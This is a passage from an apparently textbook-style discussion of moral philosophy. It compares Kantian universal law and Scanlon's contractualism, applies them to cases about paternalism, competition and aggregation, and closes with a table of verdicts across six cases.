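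The claim that Kant's formulas agree is doubtful for Kim and colleagues' version of universal law. McDonald points out that a world full of unfair contracts is conceivable, so their generalization principle doesn't forbid such contracts. They leave out Kant's second test, which is whether we could rationally *will* such a world. Sanwoolu uses that test in discussing the oven, so that version has a better chance of ruling out the contracts. But its defenders have to explain why nobody could rationally will a world where people may sell their freedom, and that explanation may well depend on what people are owed as persons.

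### Principles nobody could reasonably reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon starts from the idea that we should be able to justify our conduct to each person it affects. He holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. The people concerned are informed, under no pressure, and looking for principles to live by together.

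To apply this, we consider a principle that would permit the act and find the strongest objection that any one person would have to it. We then compare this with the strongest objection that any one person would have to each alternative. Let *c(i, p)* be the strength of person *i*'s objection to principle *p*. In a simplified form, *p* is acceptable if, for every alternative *p′*,

max c(i, p) ≤ max c(i, p′)

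where each maximum is taken over all the people. Scanlon himself gives no formula and thinks that comparing objections takes judgement, but this version makes clear that nobody's objection gets stronger because other people share it.

That answers Hooker and Kim's case. Suppose the manager's objection to going to prison has a strength of 1,000 and each shareholder's objection to a lower share price has a strength of 1. Her objection is stronger than any one shareholder's, whether there are ten shareholders or ten million, so her autonomy needs no adjustable weight. In a similar case of Scanlon's, heavy equipment has fallen on a technician at a television station, and he is getting painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they must do so at once, however many people are watching.

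Scanlon's approach also explains why Ann may take the cheese. Ben could complain about a rule that lets the faster guest have the last slice, but Ann would have the same complaint about a rule that gave it to the slower one. A rule that nobody may take what someone else wants would be worse for everybody, since the slice would go uneaten. Mill defends competition in a similar way, but he relies on its total benefits, while Scanlon requires the practice to be acceptable to each loser. The owner of the copying business may have a serious objection to losing his livelihood overnight, and perhaps he could reasonably reject any practice that doesn't give people like him some help finding other work.

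Whether paternalism is wrong depends on how much people have reason to want to decide for themselves. Scanlon says they have reason to want this because they are often the best judges of what they will enjoy, their choices can express their own tastes and values, and taking a choice away can mark them as incompetent. These reasons give the woman who refuses a transfusion a very strong objection to a principle that would let doctors override her, but they give the rider who can't be bothered to fetch his helmet a much weaker objection to being overridden. A critic might say that we are reading our existing views about rights into the word "reasonably". Scanlon can answer that his reasons are about what people want from life and why, so we can state them without first assuming that anyone has a right.

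His refusal to add up objections causes more trouble. In the minibus case, if we measure objections by each person's risk of death, Ben's is 1 and each of the ten passengers' is 0.9. So Ann must brake, as the autonomy principle also requires, even though braking will probably kill more people.

Scanlon does allow numbers to count when objections are equally strong. If we can save either one stranger or two others, the second of the two could complain that a principle of tossing a coin gives her presence no weight, since we would have tossed the coin even without her. This argument doesn't cover the passengers, because their objections are slightly weaker than Ben's. Scanlon also suggests, more tentatively, that we might add up harms that are nearly as serious as the one on the other side. Ten nine-in-ten chances of death would then outweigh one certain death, but no number of disappointed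 football fans could outweigh the technician's pain. That seems about right, although we still have to decide how serious a harm must be before it counts towards the total.

### Six cases compared

The table below gives verdicts on whether each act is permissible. In the medication case, telling the supervisor doesn't take away any of the patient's privileges. An asterisk marks a verdict inferred from the principle rather than given by its defenders or critics.

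In the medication case, the machine doesn't use the patient for anyone else's ends by telling the supervisor, so the rule against using people allows it. Scanlon's principle counts against telling, because patients generally have a strong reason to object to carers passing on what they were told in confidence, and the only benefit here is that the patient would be slightly more comfortable. In the braking case, Ann doesn't use Ben even if she runs him over, because she would have driven on in the same way if the road had been empty. Only the positive duty to treat him as an end could require her to brake.

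| Act | Autonomy principle | Pro tanto weighing | Rightful means | Not merely as means | Scanlon's principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann takes the last slice of cheese | no | yes, if Ben's disappointment isn't a harm that counts* | yes* | yes* | yes* |
| Ann pulls Ben away from a car he hasn't seen | yes | yes* | yes, if we may presume his permission* | yes* | yes* |
| Ann holds back Ben, who knows the risk | only if his plan is unethical* | depends on how much his free choice weighs* | no* | yes, unless treating him as an end rules it out* | depends on how much reason he has to want the choice* |
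| A defender forcibly holds back the attacker | yes | yes* | yes* | yes* | yes* |
| The machine tells the supervisor that the patient refused his medicine | yes | no | depends on whether he has a right to confidentiality* | yes* | probably not* |
| Ann doesn't brake for Ben, with Carl close behind | no | no, unless braking is much more dangerous* | no* | yes, unless treating him as an end rules it out* | no* |
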